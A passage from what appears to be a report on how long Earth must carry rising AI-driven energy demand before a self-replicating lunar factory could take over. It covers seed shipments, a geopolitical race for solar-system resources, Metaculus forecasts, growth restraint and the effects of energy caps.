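Hardly anyone has done the work that could settle how long Earth would carry the load. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a huge population of superhuman AIs to invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI thinks such claims are incomplete, and proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. The only public example it could think of is Binder's work on solar power. For this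 report's question, the technology would be a lunar factory that copies itself, and the estimate would supply t0 and Ts, the two numbers with the least evidence behind them.

### Sending more than one seed

A fast-growing Earth economy could keep shipping equipment to space, which would raise the share of demand that space supplies even if space industry never grew faster than Earth's. Suppose demand and space industry both double every year, and each year Earth ships equipment that can supply 1% of that year's demand. The industry built from earlier shipments grows as fast as demand, so its share stays the same and each new shipment adds about one percentage point. After 20 years, space supplies roughly 20% of demand.

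Steady shipments close the gap only linearly, and they have to grow as fast as demand. The first year's shipment would be about 32,000 tonnes of machinery, or some 650 flights. Ten years later, the shipments would take 660,000 flights a year, about 75 an hour, and space would supply about 10% of demand.

A country without the largest economy could still send the largest seed. If its output were a tenth of the leader's, it could match the leader's seed by putting ten times the share of its output into space. That would be a strange choice while growth on Earth gave higher returns, unless its government cared more about the far future than about the next decade.

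### A race for the solar system

Governments might have such a motive. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson considers whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. One way is to seize unclaimed resources, and whoever controlled the Sun's output would hold more than 99.9% of all resources.

He leaves open whether a leading country could get far more than its fair share. If a country with 60% of world output can claim only 60% of the solar system, the race doesn't widen its lead, but it could still make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, the leader eventually reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. They can't catch up if the leader claims the solar system while it is ahead.

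In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. They listed several advantages of going first, including access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failures, and material that doesn't need to be launched from Earth. They also discussed whether Starship could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity.

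Such a race would probably bring t0 forward. A government that feared losing the solar system might pay for a seed ten years before a company could justify one, and in the fourth row of the table, moving t0 from year 3 to year 10 loses seven years of relief. But the same rivalry would push both countries to build as fast as possible on Earth, since the rockets and the seed come from there. If demand doubles every year and capacity in space doubles every six months, bringing the seed forward a year only offsets two extra doublings of demand on Earth.

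Davidson also considers whether a country or trading bloc with over half of world output could leave the rest behind, since growth might speed up as an economy gets larger. He doubts this would happen without a great effort to stop technology from spreading, because American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. In his example, American AIs teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots starts out in Germany too. If he is right, the demand for land and power would spread to most industrial countries, not only the ones that lead in AI.

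### What forecasters expect

On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) posed the question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the thinking work people do. In December 2024, 37 forecasters put the chance at 1%. In November 2025, the date of the latest figure found, 46 forecasters put it at 0.3%.

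Such low odds are plausible, but they are weak evidence about the gap. Even in the optimistic illustration, space industry supplies only 16 megawatts in year 5. Relieving Earth also doesn't require a Dyson swarm, since 6 petawatts is about one part in 64 billion of the Sun's output.

In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024), the middle estimate in August 2025 was 422,000 terawatt-hours a year. That is an average of 48 terawatts, 2.7 times today's use and about twice the low estimate of what renewables could supply alongside other uses of land. Together with the tiny odds on a swarm, this suggests these forecasters expect Earth to carry nearly all of a much heavier load, though only 28 people answered.

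The second forecast points to slower change. In October 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the world economy to be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with a range of 3.4% to 11.6%. That would be very fast by past standards, but the economy would double only about every ten years, while Binder expects an automated economy to double its physical output every year or two. The growth forecast is also hard to reconcile with the energy forecast, because five years at 7.4% would make the economy only 43% larger. Different small groups answered the two questions, so it isn't safe to treat their answers as one view.

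### Slow growth and agreed restraint

If AI adds little to growth, the gap would be small. At 2% growth a year, world energy use would take 93 years to rise from 18 terawatts to 114. At 7.4%, the rate forecasters expect for the economy, it would take 26 years. People could build wind farms, better panels and a Moon base in that time, although space industry would probably develop more slowly too.

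Governments could also agree to hold growth back, though Binder doubts they could enforce the agreement. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, he writes, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. If a holdout with 5% of the world's industry doubled its output every year while everyone else's stayed flat, it would match the rest combined in a little over four years.

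That argument assumes the holdout can do everything itself. Davidson points out that no country can make advanced chips alone, and sketches a case where a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. Countries that agreed to restrain growth could refuse to sell chips, chip-making machines and robots to one that didn't, and with most of the world's industry between them, they would suffer much less than the holdout. Cutting off a holdout this way is easier to imagine for a small country than for the United States or China, and it would get harder every year as robots got better at making what the holdout used to import.

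A temporary agreement could be useful. In the illustration, if demand stopped growing for three years while work on the lunar factory continued, the load on Earth would be an eighth of what it would otherwise be at every later date until growth ended for good. If that work paused too, the same problem would arrive three years later.

### What a cap would do

Governments could instead let growth go on and cap what AI may take from Earth. For a cap C, the wait between demand reaching the cap and space being able to supply as much again is

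t0 + Ts × log2(C/S0) − Td × log2(C/D0)

The table uses the illustration's demand and seed, with three doubling times for space.

| Cap | Demand reaches it | Wait if space doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terawatt | Year 4 | 8.8 years | 19 years | 39 years |
| 23 terawatts | Year 9 | 6.5 years | 19 years | 43 years |
| 114 terawatts | Year 11 | 5.4 years | 19 years | 46 years |
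| 6 petawatts | Year 17 | 2.5 years | 19 years | 51 years |

When space industry grows faster than demand, a tighter cap means a longer wait, because demand reaches the cap early. This is the strongest practical objection to strict caps, since AI's owners would spend years pushing against them. Space industry still matches a smaller cap sooner, in year 15 for 23 terawatts instead of year 19 for 6 petawatts. If space industry doubles as fast as demand, the cap does not affect the wait, and if it grows more slowly, a tighter cap shortens the wait. Space industry is more likely to take a year or longer to double, so letting demand grow to 6 petawatts would probably not shorten the wait.

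AI would keep growing under a cap. If compute per watt keeps improving 1.25x to 1.4x a year, the compute stock grows four- to ninefold during the six and a half years at 23 terawatts. Better software could increase the number of AI copies by an even larger factor, if it hasn't reached its limits by then.

A cap would also change the other inputs, because companies with no room to expand on the ground would have more reason to pay for a large seed and to start early. Either could shorten the wait by years. The cap need not restrict the launches, because the methane for 1,200 flights could generate about 9 terawatt-hours of electricity, about 2% of what data centres used in 2025.

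How governments write the cap matters as much as its size. A limit on the total energy that industry takes from Earth keeps the load within safe bounds, but AI companies could still outbid households for the energy it allows. A limit on AI's share of the electricity supply protects other users but lets the load grow with supply. In the illustration, data centres would reach a 10% share of today's electricity in less than three years and could then grow only as fast as the grid. Protecting people from both problems requires both limits, adopted by enough countries that construction can't just move to places without them.

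A fixed cap would keep Earth's load at the capped level even after space could take over. Owners of solar farms and data centres on the ground will keep running what they have already paid for as long as it covers its running costs. To get the land back, governments would have to lower the cap as capacity in space grew, or buy out the sites.
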